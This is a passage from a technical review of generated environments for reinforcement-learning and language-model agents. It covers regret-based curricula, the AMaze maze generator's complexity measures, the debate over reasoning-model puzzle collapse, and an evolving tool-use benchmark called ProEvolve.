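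*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED to roughly the level of the replay methods, partly by making its networks' actions more random. Later that year, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the algorithms to run much faster in *minimax* (2023) and repeated the maze test, using a version of PAIRED with this extra randomness. With the new software, PAIRED overtook training on random levels. Its solve rate rose from 52% to 63%, while the rate for random levels fell from 62% to 55%. PLR and ACCEL stayed ahead of both, at 82% and 83%.

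Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested agents on generated mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than the training levels. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of them, PLR's solved 25%, and the other methods' agents solved almost none. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, like the wall follower in the 360-maze experiment, and here they had more than 5,000 steps to do so.

### What the regret estimates tracked

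Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the estimates pick out useful levels. They mostly used JaxNav, a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using distance readings. They took an agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 random levels, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of success rates. Then they compared each level's estimated regret with the agent's success rate *p* and with what they call learnability:

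$$p(1-p)$$

This is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. Progressive PCG also tends to settle at a 50% success rate.

The estimate based on the best past score did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it was also high for levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent, which sees only part of its surroundings, predicts its own score badly, and both estimates depend on those predictions.

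Averaged over training, PLR's agents succeeded in about 85% of their attempts at the levels stored for replay, and ACCEL's succeeded in 94% to 97%. The average learnability of those levels was no more than 0.02. The algorithms were supposed to find the levels on which an agent had most to learn, but they spent much of the training on levels it could already solve.

In a version of JaxNav with four robots, the established methods did no better than training on plain random levels. With one robot, all methods had similar average success on new random levels, and in the standard maze task most did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes. The maze result differs from the 2023 rerun, where PLR and ACCEL were clearly ahead on mazes of the same kind. One possible reason is that Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm with random levels and used those settings for every method,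 which may have favoured random levels somewhat.

Sampling for Learnability regularly tries the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability. The agent succeeded in about 59% of its attempts at the chosen levels. The method needs many extra trials, but on a fast simulator one training run in JaxNav took 46 minutes instead of 42.

Rutherford and colleagues also removed every unsolvable level and chose among the rest by 1 − *p*, which is close to true regret when success is worth 1. This did about as well as learnability, so regret itself wasn't the problem. When the unsolvable levels were kept, the method did badly because those levels get the highest score.

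### Testing on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-designed test sets for two reasons. The choice of levels is arbitrary, and the tests don't address the field's main claim, that its agents cope with the worst solvable levels. They propose a different test:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent ten times on each, and find the α% of levels where it succeeds least often.
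3. Run it again on those levels only, and report the average success rate of the new runs.

Statisticians call an average over only the worst results, such as an agent's success rate on its worst tenth of levels, "conditional value at risk". Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of attempts on each of 10,000 levels. Agent B always succeeds on 9,000 of them and never on the other 1,000, which all have a long dead end beside the goal. Both average 90%, but on their worst tenth of levels, A scores 90% and B scores 0%. This difference matters to anyone relying on the agent in an unfamiliar building.

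The third step matters because some levels look bad only by chance. Every level is equally hard for A, but in its first ten attempts per level, it would succeed seven times or fewer on about 700 of the 10,000 levels. Its lowest-scoring thousand levels would average about 72%. The new runs bring that average back to 90%.

In both the single-robot task and the standard maze task, agents trained on learnable levels did clearly better on their worst levels than agents trained by other methods. The methods had differed little on average over all levels, or on a handful of hand-designed mazes. The result also depends on the generator. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in the test mazes, all the methods did about equally well even on their worst levels.

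Each agent has its own worst levels, so the test can't show which of two agents is better on a given level. To compare methods level by level, Rutherford and colleagues counted how many levels each method solved more often than the other.

### Structures a generator never makes

A worst-fraction test covers only the levels its generator can produce. If a layout appears in one random level out of a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. The river on the starting row in Frogs would never appear in a sample of any size, but a person can draw a level that has it.

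Layouts with an obvious purpose are often ones that random placement will almost never produce. For example, four square rooms joined by doorways need no more blocks than an ordinary random level, but randomly placed blocks are very unlikely to form them. Buildings and roads are full of such regular layouts, so an agent meant to operate there needs to be tested on levels that include them.

In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained agents to drive on generated tracks, each defined by at most 12 points, and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate for 12 points to describe. Agents trained with robust PLR scored 534 on average, against 341 for agents trained on random tracks and 19 for those trained with PAIRED. These results are better evidence of transfer than results on any number of new tracks from the same generator, because the circuits' designers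 had no interest in the algorithms. They also show that choosing among generated levels can help agents on levels the generator can't make, though it didn't with PAIRED.

People can also design tests that change only one thing about a game, which a random generator would rarely do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) took agents trained on Atari games and tested them on altered versions of the same games. The agents' scores dropped on most of the variations, including some that made the game simpler.

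Still, the eight mazes that many papers share are few enough, and used often enough, to invite environment overfitting.

### Work since 2024

Earlier theoretical guarantees applied only if training converged. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) presented an algorithm that provably converges, and it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. *TRACED* (2025) proposed a new estimate of regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) used learnability instead.

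In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes and found that training on learnable levels did poorly. In most random levels the agent can ignore the key and door and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only route. Mead and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2024 study, suggest that the final outcome of an attempt gives too little information when a small group of levels needs an extra skill.

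Their alternative compares the agent's highest prediction during an attempt with the outcome. If the agent predicts 0.8 after picking up the key and then fails to reach the goal, the level gets a high score, because the agent was apparently close to a solution. Levels the agent has never solved score zero, since they may be impossible. With this estimate, PLR became the best of the existing methods in the mazes with keys. A new method that builds each level while the agent explores it did better, especially when the training levels were larger, but took about four times as long to train.

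Mead and colleagues tested agents on the usual eight mazes, altered so that the agent had to open the door. These mazes directly test whether an agent can use a key, but they don't measure how often it would fail on other levels. A test that scores each agent on the small fraction of random levels where it does worst could have complemented them. For example, if 2% of solvable random levels needed the key, an agent that never learned to use it might still average 98%, but it would score zero on its worst 1%.

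## AMaze: measuring how complex and misleading a maze is

Gravina and colleagues had to run objective search fifty times in a maze to determine whether it was deceptive, and regret can't be estimated until an agent has tried the level. A measure computed from the maze alone would need much less computation and couldn't favour the algorithm used for testing. The usual measure of this kind is the length of the shortest route, which *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* used to measure complexity. In *AMaze*, Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2025) propose two others, Surprisingness and Deceptiveness.

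AMaze is also the name of their generator, which they had described in a 2024 preprint. Its mazes contain signs, and the experimenter decides how often they point the wrong way.

### Corridors and signs

The generator takes a width, a height and a seed, and carves the corridors by depth-first search, backing up whenever it gets stuck. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It sees only the square it is standing on and knows only which side it came from, so without help it could do no better than guess at an intersection. The generator therefore adds signs along the route to the goal:

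- A clue stands at an intersection and points the right way.
- A trap replaces a clue, at a rate the experimenter sets, and points towards a dead end.
- A lure stands in a corridor, also at a set rate, and points at a wall or back the way the agent came.

An agent can recognize a lure from the walls around it, but a trap points down an open corridor, and the agent may only discover many steps later that following it was a mistake.

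Mazes fall into five classes based on their signs. In trivial mazes, the generator has blocked every intersection. Simple mazes have only clues. Mazes in the "lures" and "traps" classes have clues and one kind of bad sign, and complex mazes have clues and both kinds. A short string records all of a maze's settings. For example, "M16_10x10_U" is the maze with seed 16, measuring 10 by 10 squares, with its intersections blocked.

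An agent can receive each square either as a small grey image or as eight numbers. The first four numbers describe the east, north, west and south sides, with 1 for a wall, 0 for an opening and 0.5 for the side the agent came from. The other four show the sign. Its position among the four gives the direction, and its value gives the kind, which in the published experiment was 1 for a clue, 0.5 for a trap and 0.25 for a lure. AMaze's documentation includes the example

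$$[1,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5]$$

Here the agent has come from the west, a wall blocks the east, and a trap points south. North is the only exit left, so an agent that has learned what 0.5 means can work out the right move. Where four corridors meet, a trap still leaves two exits, so the agent has to guess between them.

In AMaze, "deceptive" describes signs that mislead the agent, whereas in the evolutionary experiments closeness to the goal misled the search algorithm. AMaze's reward does not depend on distance from the goal. The agent receives a large reward for reaching the goal and small penalties for each step, collision and step back. The hard maze of 2008 contains no signs, so its Deceptiveness would be zero.

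### Surprisingness

Surprisingness is the entropy of what an agent sees on the best route through a maze. If the agent receives input *i* on a share $p_i$ of that route, then

$$S = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

with one term for each different input. Suppose the route has eight squares. Four look the same, two more share a second appearance, and the last two are each unique. The frequencies are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and

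$$S = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

If all eight squares looked the same, *S* would be 0. If all eight looked different, it would be 3.

Surprisingness doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, and a route twice as long with the same mix of inputs has the same score. But a route of *n* squares can score at most log₂ *n* bits, so a small maze can't score high.

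The complexity of large mazes is also limited. A corridor square without a sign can appear in only twelve ways, since the agent enters from one of four sides and leaves by one of the other three. Including the start and goal squares, a trivial maze of any size has about 14 inputs, or 3.8 bits at most. With one kind each of clue, trap and lure, the limit is about 120 inputs, or 7 bits. To go higher, an experimenter has to add more kinds of sign, which the generator allows.

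### Deceptiveness

The second measure asks how often the same arrangement of walls comes with different misleading signs. Godin-Dubois and colleagues define it as

$$D(M) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{cells}(M)}\ \sum_{\substack{s \,\in\, \text{traps}(M)\\ s[0:3]=c}} -p(s \mid c)\,\log_2 p(s \mid c)$$

Here *c* is a layout, meaning the first four of the eight numbers. The set traps(*M*) contains every input with a misleading sign, lures included, and the second sum covers only those with layout *c*. The term *p(s | c)* is the share of that layout's appearances in which the agent receives input *s*.

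Take a layout that carries a trap a quarter of the time and a clue otherwise, with the trap always pointing the same way. It adds

$$-\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

The clue adds nothing to Deceptiveness, because the sum covers only misleading inputs. If the layout always has that trap, the trap adds −1 · log₂ 1 = 0. A maze could therefore have a trap at every intersection and still have a Deceptiveness of zero.

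The traps in a layout often point in different directions, and each direction counts as a separate input. The table shows how many bits one layout adds.

| Share of appearances with a trap | Traps all point the same way | Traps point two ways equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| Always | 0 | 1.00 |

With one direction, the value peaks when about 37% of the appearances have a trap, so a layout that misleads 75% of the time counts as less deceptive than one that misleads 25% of the time. With two directions, the value peaks at about 74%.

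Godin-Dubois and colleagues describe Deceptiveness both as how "dangerous" a maze is and as the ambiguity of the environment. The formula is closer to ambiguity and doesn't measure danger. A layout that always carries the same trap scores zero, which is reasonable if the agent learns in that maze, because it can memorize one response to the walls and ignore the sign. But the same maze would be about as dangerous as possible for an agent trained where most signs are clues.

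Even as a measure of ambiguity, the formula is lopsided because it leaves out the clues. It gives different values to a layout with one trap in four and a layout with three in four, whereas ordinary entropy would give both 0.81 bits, assuming that all the clues in each layout also point one way. The formula also gives every layout equal weight, however rare, so a layout that appears twice, once with a trap, adds as much as one that appears forty times with twenty traps. A layout that appears only once, with a trap, adds nothing, although that trap may be the one that stops the agent.

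Deceptiveness also doesn't measure how hard the signs are to tell apart. A trap with a value of 0.99 would be much harder to distinguish from a clue than one with a value of 0.5, but the maze's Deceptiveness would be the same. AMaze's source code lists a third measure for this, Inseparability, but marks it as not implemented.

### Half a million mazes

To map the range of mazes the generator can produce, Godin-Dubois and colleagues computed both measures for 500,000 mazes. They drew 100,000 from each of the five classes, according to AMaze's *Miscellaneous* page. Trivial mazes had between 2 and 4 bits of Surprisingness, which fits the limit of about 3.8. Mazes with only traps added to the clues tended towards high Deceptiveness, while those with only lures added tended towards high Surprisingness. Complex mazes reached the highest combinations of the two.

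The two measures therefore don't simply duplicate each other, and an experimenter can look for a maze that is high on one and low on the other. The map also shows that the generator's output is varied. But no agent ran in these 500,000 mazes, so the map can't show that a maze high on both measures is harder than one low on both.

### Three ways of training an agent

The training experiment used the eight-number inputs and two algorithms, A2C and PPO, with their default settings. Each kind of training had a budget of three million steps.

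Direct training used the whole budget on one complex maze of 20 by 20 squares, in which half the intersections had traps. The agent practised in all four rotations of this maze so that it couldn't succeed by always heading for the same corner.

Gradual training ended in the same maze but went through ten stages of 300,000 steps. It began with a 5-by-5 maze without intersections, and the mazes grew at every stage. Lures appeared at the fourth stage and traps at the sixth.

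In human-guided training, a person chose the mazes. After a first stage in a simple maze, the person designed three mazes, and a separate copy of the agent trained in each for up to 100,000 steps. The person then picked the best copy, designed three more mazes, and continued in this way for ten stages. The discarded copies used two-thirds of the training steps, so the final agent had learned for only about a million steps.

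Godin-Dubois and colleagues then tested the finished agents in 18 new mazes. They had generated 10,000 mazes for each of six combinations of signs and kept the ones with the lowest, median and highest complexity. The published success rates are all consistent with 72 attempts per agent, so each agent probably faced every test maze in four rotations. In a separate test, they presented the agent with every possible input, one at a time, without a maze. This avoids the risk that one wrong turn ends an attempt and hides everything else the agent has learned.

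| Training | Algorithm | Success rate: median agent | Success rate: best agent | Inputs handled correctly: median agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A2C | 34% | 35% | 74% |
| Direct | PPO | 33% | 78% | 72% |
| Gradual | A2C | 26% | 40% | 73% |
| Gradual | PPO | 62% | 71% | 76% |
| Human-guided | A2C | 51% | 79% | 72% |
| Human-guided | PPO | 67% | 81% | 75% |

The paper reports median gains of 50% to 100% over direct training, which is true of three of the four comparisons of success rates. With PPO, gradual training raised the median success rate by 90% and human-guided training roughly doubled it. With A2C, human-guided training raised it by 51%, but gradual training lowered it by 24%. The share of inputs handled correctly barely changed in any comparison.

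Half of the test mazes appear to contain no traps. An agent that ignored lures and followed every sign at an intersection would solve all of those mazes and score about 50%. The median agent from direct training did worse than that, and only PPO with gradual or human-guided training did clearly better. On the test of single inputs, the same simple agent would score 70% to 75%, depending on whether each input or each kind of input counts equally. All six medians are within about a percentage point of that range. Most of the agents had evidently not learned to deal with traps, although they had trained with many of them.

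### What the training comparison leaves unsettled

The paper doesn't report how many agents were trained in each way. The "10 replicates" it mentions refer to measurements of speed. Four of the six median success rates fall halfway between two possible scores, which can happen only with an even number of agents, but that number could be four or forty. Without the group sizes, the best agents are hard to compare, because a larger group is likely to contain a better one. The best human-guided agent succeeded in 81% of its attempts and the best directly trained one in 78%, a difference of only two attempts out of 72.

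Direct training also used only one maze, in four rotations, while gradual training used ten different mazes. In the Procgen experiments, agents trained on few levels memorized them, so the advantage of gradual training with PPO could come from seeing ten mazes rather than from seeing the easy ones first. Training another group of agents on ten full-sized complex mazes, for 300,000 steps each, would distinguish between these explanations.

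Human-guided training also has this advantage. In addition, the person picked the best of three copies at every stage, including the last, and nobody did this for the other agents. The gain may come partly from this selection and have little to do with the person's choice of mazes. However, the human-guided agents did well with a third of the training.

The person's choices are also hard to repeat. Godin-Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that someone may not follow a strict policy between runs or even within one. They sorted the choices into careful ones, which introduced a new difficulty only after the agent had mastered the last, risky ones, which exposed the agent to unfair conditions, and moderate ones in between. Careful choices tended to produce better agents with PPO and worse ones with A2C. The researchers call these findings tentative, and AMaze's project page lists a study of the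 human trainer's influence as in progress.

Because a short string describes each maze, an experimenter could at least record the sequence of mazes a person chose and train new agents on it. If the new agents did as well as the original, the benefit would come from the sequence itself. If they did worse, it probably came from the person adapting to the original agent's progress. Reusing recorded sequences would also make human-guided training repeatable, which it isn't now.

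All the tests came from the same generator as the training mazes, with the same kinds of corridor and the same three sign values. Even the test that presented every possible input covered only the inputs that these three values can produce. An agent that learned to distrust a sign of 0.5 might well fail with a trap of 0.6, and no test in the paper would detect this.

### Control and speed

AMaze is useful because an experimenter can change one property of a maze at a time. For example, they can raise the trap rate while keeping the size and lure rate the same, which Procgen's seeds don't allow. Godin-Dubois and colleagues compared AMaze with other libraries on control and on the time needed for 1,000 steps.

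| Library | What the agent receives | Seconds per 1,000 steps | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMaze | Eight numbers | 0.010 | Extensive |
| AMaze | Image | 0.025 | Extensive |
| Procgen | Image | 0.031 | Modes |
| DeepMind Lab2D | Either | 0.056 | Script |
| AMaze, continuous movement | Image | 0.102 | Extensive |
| Atari games | Image | 0.400 | Modes |
| MazeExplorer | Image | 0.553 | Extensive |

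"Modes" means the experimenter can only choose among built-in settings, and "script" means changes require programming. The researchers assigned the labels using their own judgement of each library's documentation and code. MazeExplorer is the only other library in the comparison with "extensive" control. It builds three-dimensional mazes on the video game *Doom* and takes about 22 times as long as AMaze with images.

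Procgen is nearly as fast as AMaze with images, even though it draws whole game scenes in colour and AMaze's images are tiny. In the speed test that Godin-Dubois and colleagues ran for a shorter paper on the software, AMaze's images were between 11 and 21 pixels wide. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose AMaze over a three-dimensional simulator, but the reason to choose it over Procgen is the control it offers.

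### Do the measures predict failure?

A difficulty measure is useful if agents fail more often in mazes that score higher on it, and if it predicts failure better than simpler measures such as maze size or route length. Godin-Dubois and colleagues don't test this. They chose their 18 mazes to have low, medium and high complexity, which would have allowed a first look, but the paper gives only averages over all 18.

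There is a good argument for using Surprisingness to measure the difficulty of mazes like these. An agent that has no memory and always responds to an input in the same way will handle a given kind of corridor square correctly either every time or never. Adding fifty squares of a kind it has mastered makes the route longer but no harder, as long as the agent has enough time. The difficulty depends on how many different inputs the route contains, because the agent may have learned the wrong response to any of them. Surprisingness tends to rise with that number, which path length doesn't measure.

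Both entropies give little weight to rare inputs, even though getting one input wrong is enough to stop the agent. A single trap on a route of 100 squares adds only 0.07 bits to Surprisingness, and it adds nothing to Deceptiveness if its layout appears only once. Counting the different inputs, or the traps, might predict failure better than either entropy.

Evidence from other environments suggests that a plausible measure of difficulty can still predict performance poorly. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2019) correlated the number of turns in the best path through simulated buildings with a score that combines success and efficiency. The correlations were between −0.12 and −0.24 for two learned navigators and a classical one, so turns accounted for at most 6% of the variation. In the 360-maze experiment, path length explained more than three-quarters of the variation. The two figures aren't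 quite comparable, because the first is based on single attempts, which vary more than success rates averaged over many runs.

How hard an environment is to learn can depend more on what the agent sees than on the environment's structure. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, examined measures of difficulty from reinforcement learning theory. One is the diameter, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two situations that are farthest apart. Another depends on how much worse each wrong action is than the right one, since small differences are hard to learn. Both were poor predictors of how well deep reinforcement learning agents did. The same environment could be far harder for an agent that received images than for one that received a compact list of numbers.

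According to AMaze's *Basic usage* page, the measures depend in theory on the agent, but the code always computes them from the eight numbers, even when the agent sees images. An agent that has to learn to tell an arrow from a blot has a harder task than one given the numbers, yet the maze gets the same two scores for both.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes a measure based on how far ahead an algorithm must plan exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the remaining options. The paper compares the measure's predictions with PPO's actual performance in 155 environments and finds a close correlation. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for Surprisingness and Deceptiveness.

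Other researchers have started to use the two measures. Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator*, used them to grade mazes for testing teams of language-model agents. The best success rate was 100% in medium mazes and about 77% in hard ones. But the hard mazes were also larger, at 25 squares wide compared with 18, so size alone might account for the drop.

Matched pairs would remove this ambiguity. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark of visual maze solving, includes six pairs of mazes that share a seed and differ in whether they contain traps. Separate groups vary size while holding wall density constant, or the reverse. AMaze could produce thousands of sets of mazes with the same corridors but trap rates from zero to one. Deceptiveness should level off or fall at the highest rates, so if agents kept failing more often there, the trap rate would predict failure better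 than deceptiveness does.

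## Generated puzzles and tool environments for language-model agents

The agents in Procgen and AMaze began with random networks, so they learned each game only from the levels researchers gave them. A language model, by contrast, has trained on much of the public internet before anyone tests it. Outsiders rarely know exactly what the training text contained, so they can't separate training problems from held-out ones or calculate a generalisation gap.

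A generator solves part of this, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that didn't exist until the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models did worse on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 problems, although human contestants did better in 2025. They point to this as a sign that memorised answers affect scores, since the 2024 problems had been online for longer and were more likely to be in the training text.

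Even when the instances are new, a model's training data may describe the puzzle itself. If the puzzle is famous, the data probably includes its rules, the usual strategy and a program that solves it at any size. New instances then test whether the model can apply familiar rules and methods, and a good score doesn't show that it could handle unfamiliar rules.

### Four puzzles in increasing sizes

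Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted to see how accuracy changes as a problem grows. They chose four puzzles whose size they could set:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, in at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
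- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. An attempt failed if it contained any wrong move. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with otherwise similar models that don't. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

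On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind solved any beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were mostly far below the limit on output length. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

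A sudden collapse in the score doesn't require a sudden change in the model, though. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of solving Tower of Hanoi is then

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With *p* = 0.99, the model solves the puzzle in 73% of attempts with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. The success rate falls because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, while the error rate per move stays the same.

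A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. It would put the first mistake at about the same move in all large puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. The model also failed at about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If they are right, the results partly measure how familiar each puzzle was, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

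The generated puzzles also vary little. Tower of Hanoi always starts with every disk on the first peg, and the Blocks World puzzles follow a fixed pattern, so each has only one instance of each size. The 25 attempts at a given size are therefore all attempts at the same puzzle.

In one of the paper's own checks, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks when it always chose its most probable next token. With the usual random choice of tokens, it solved the four-block puzzle 44% of the time and didn't collapse until 30 blocks. Always choosing the most probable token gives essentially the same answer every time, so the failure at four blocks is one failure on one arrangement. Random starting arrangements would have given a proper success rate. They are possible in Tower of Hanoi too, since eight disks have 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements, and most of them aren't the starting point of the textbook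 solution.

### River crossings with no solution

In the first version of the experiment, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, and Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat. The scoring program had counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure, including any in which a model recognised that there was no solution.

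A short program could have caught this. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible situations. A computer can search them all almost instantly.

Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to five pairs. They argue that their conclusion stands because most of the models failed the version with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes 11 crossings.

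In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, apparently including the three-pair puzzle that the Apple researchers base their defence on. It also reliably moved 100 pairs in a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat.

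With a four-person boat, one actor and agent can ferry the other pairs across one at a time without breaking the rule about who can be together. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but they all follow the same pattern. No such routine works with a three-person boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, just as path length is in a maze with a long, straight corridor.

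Impossible tasks also occur in tests of agents that operate computers. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The review covered only recorded failures, so it does not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

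### Answers too long to write

In a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen also objects to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens. A 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which is more than the models were allowed. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

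If a model only stops early, the moves it lists before stopping should all be correct. In the Apple experiment, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), another set of generated reasoning problems, includes an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, put a large disk on a smaller one, continued with illegal moves, and wrote after 63 moves that it had finished.

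Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested more directly whether answer length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at only four disks, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

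Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen admits to running few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this mostly shows that the models knew the method. That is compatible with the Apple result that supplying the algorithm didn't help, because a model can know how to solve the puzzle and still make a mistake while carrying out hundreds of steps. Someone who lets the model run its own code may never notice these mistakes.

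The exact collapse points were measured on models from the first half of 2025 and don't show where current models would fail. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, by July 2026. The broad claim that reasoning models can't solve problems in general has not held up. The faults in the test design still matter, because even a stronger model would score zero on a puzzle with no solution.

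### A shop that changes by program

Many language-model agents work through tools, which are functions that look up an order, for example, or cancel a flight. Companies keep changing such tools, but most benchmarks keep them fixed. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a system called ProEvolve that produces successive versions of the same environment:

1. It represents the environment as a graph. The points are pieces of data, such as a customer number or an order, and the arrows are relations or tools that lead from one piece to another.
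2. A language model proposes a change to the graph. The first change adds a feature, such as payment by instalments. The next adds shortcuts, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything they have bought. The last removes tools.
3. The system writes the code for the new version and runs tests on it. A version with a defective tool can't serve as the basis for the next one.
4. To make a task, it picks a connected part of the current graph, creates the customers and orders that the task needs, and works through a reference solution.
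5. Another language model plays the customer, and moves on to the next request only when the agent has supplied the required facts. The score is the share of requests that the agent satisfies.

Scoring by facts lets an agent use any sequence of tool calls. A fixed list of correct tool calls would go out of date as soon as the tools changed.

Li and colleagues applied the three changes 50 times to an online shop and five times to an airline booking system, producing 150 changed shops and 15 changed airline systems. Their totals of 200 and 20 also count the original once for every series. Of the changed versions, 144 shops (96.0%) and 13 airline systems (86.7%) had no tool defects. With only 15 changed airline systems, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Both defective airline systems came from the step that removes tools.

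"No defects" here means that no test failed because of a broken tool. The tests ran every changed line of code, but a line can run without an error and still return the wrong price. Counting failed tests would have been a worse measure, because a single missing import statement in one shop version caused 36 of the 48 test failures that the researchers traced to broken tools across all the shops.

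The shops are also more alike than their reported distance suggests. Li and colleagues report an average distance of 0.976 between the tool sets of different series, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. They started with 51 tools and added about 11 in the first step. If every shop kept the original 51, two shops would share at least 51 of at most about 73 tools, for a distance of no more than 0.3. The reported figure must therefore count only the added tools. The 50 series added different tools, but they are all variations on the same shop.

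The table gives the share of requests that each agent satisfied in the shop.

| Agent | Original | Features added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Qwen3 did best in the original shop and worst in the last two versions.

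Removing tools hurt all five agents compared with the version just before the removal. GPT-5 lost 32 percentage points, Claude lost 25 and DeepSeek lost 3. Li and colleagues find a drop for only four of the five because they compare each version with the original. Each version builds on the one before it, so their results for tool removal include the effects of all three changes. After the removal, GPT-5 made more tool calls than before, about 21 per task, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer existed.

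The ProEvolve paper describes these comparisons as counterfactual, meaning that they isolate the effect of one change. That would require the same tasks before and after the change, but ProEvolve draws new tasks from each version's graph, so task difficulty may have changed along with the tools. The scores also have no error bars. Each version has 15 tasks on average, and if the scores come from a single series, as a caption in the paper suggests, chance could easily account for differences of ten points. Running the tasks that are possible in both versions, on many series, would give a much more reliable comparison.

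The researchers also gave agents a record of their work in earlier versions of the shop. DeepSeek's average rose from 50% to 54% with full records and to 57% with summaries, but Qwen3 and Gemini did worse with either, which suggests that notes about an old shop can mislead an agent in a new one.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), concludes that researchers have good ways to check whether generated environments work correctly. It finds much less research on whether the environments are varied, suitably complex or realistic.

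### Training in one environment and testing in another

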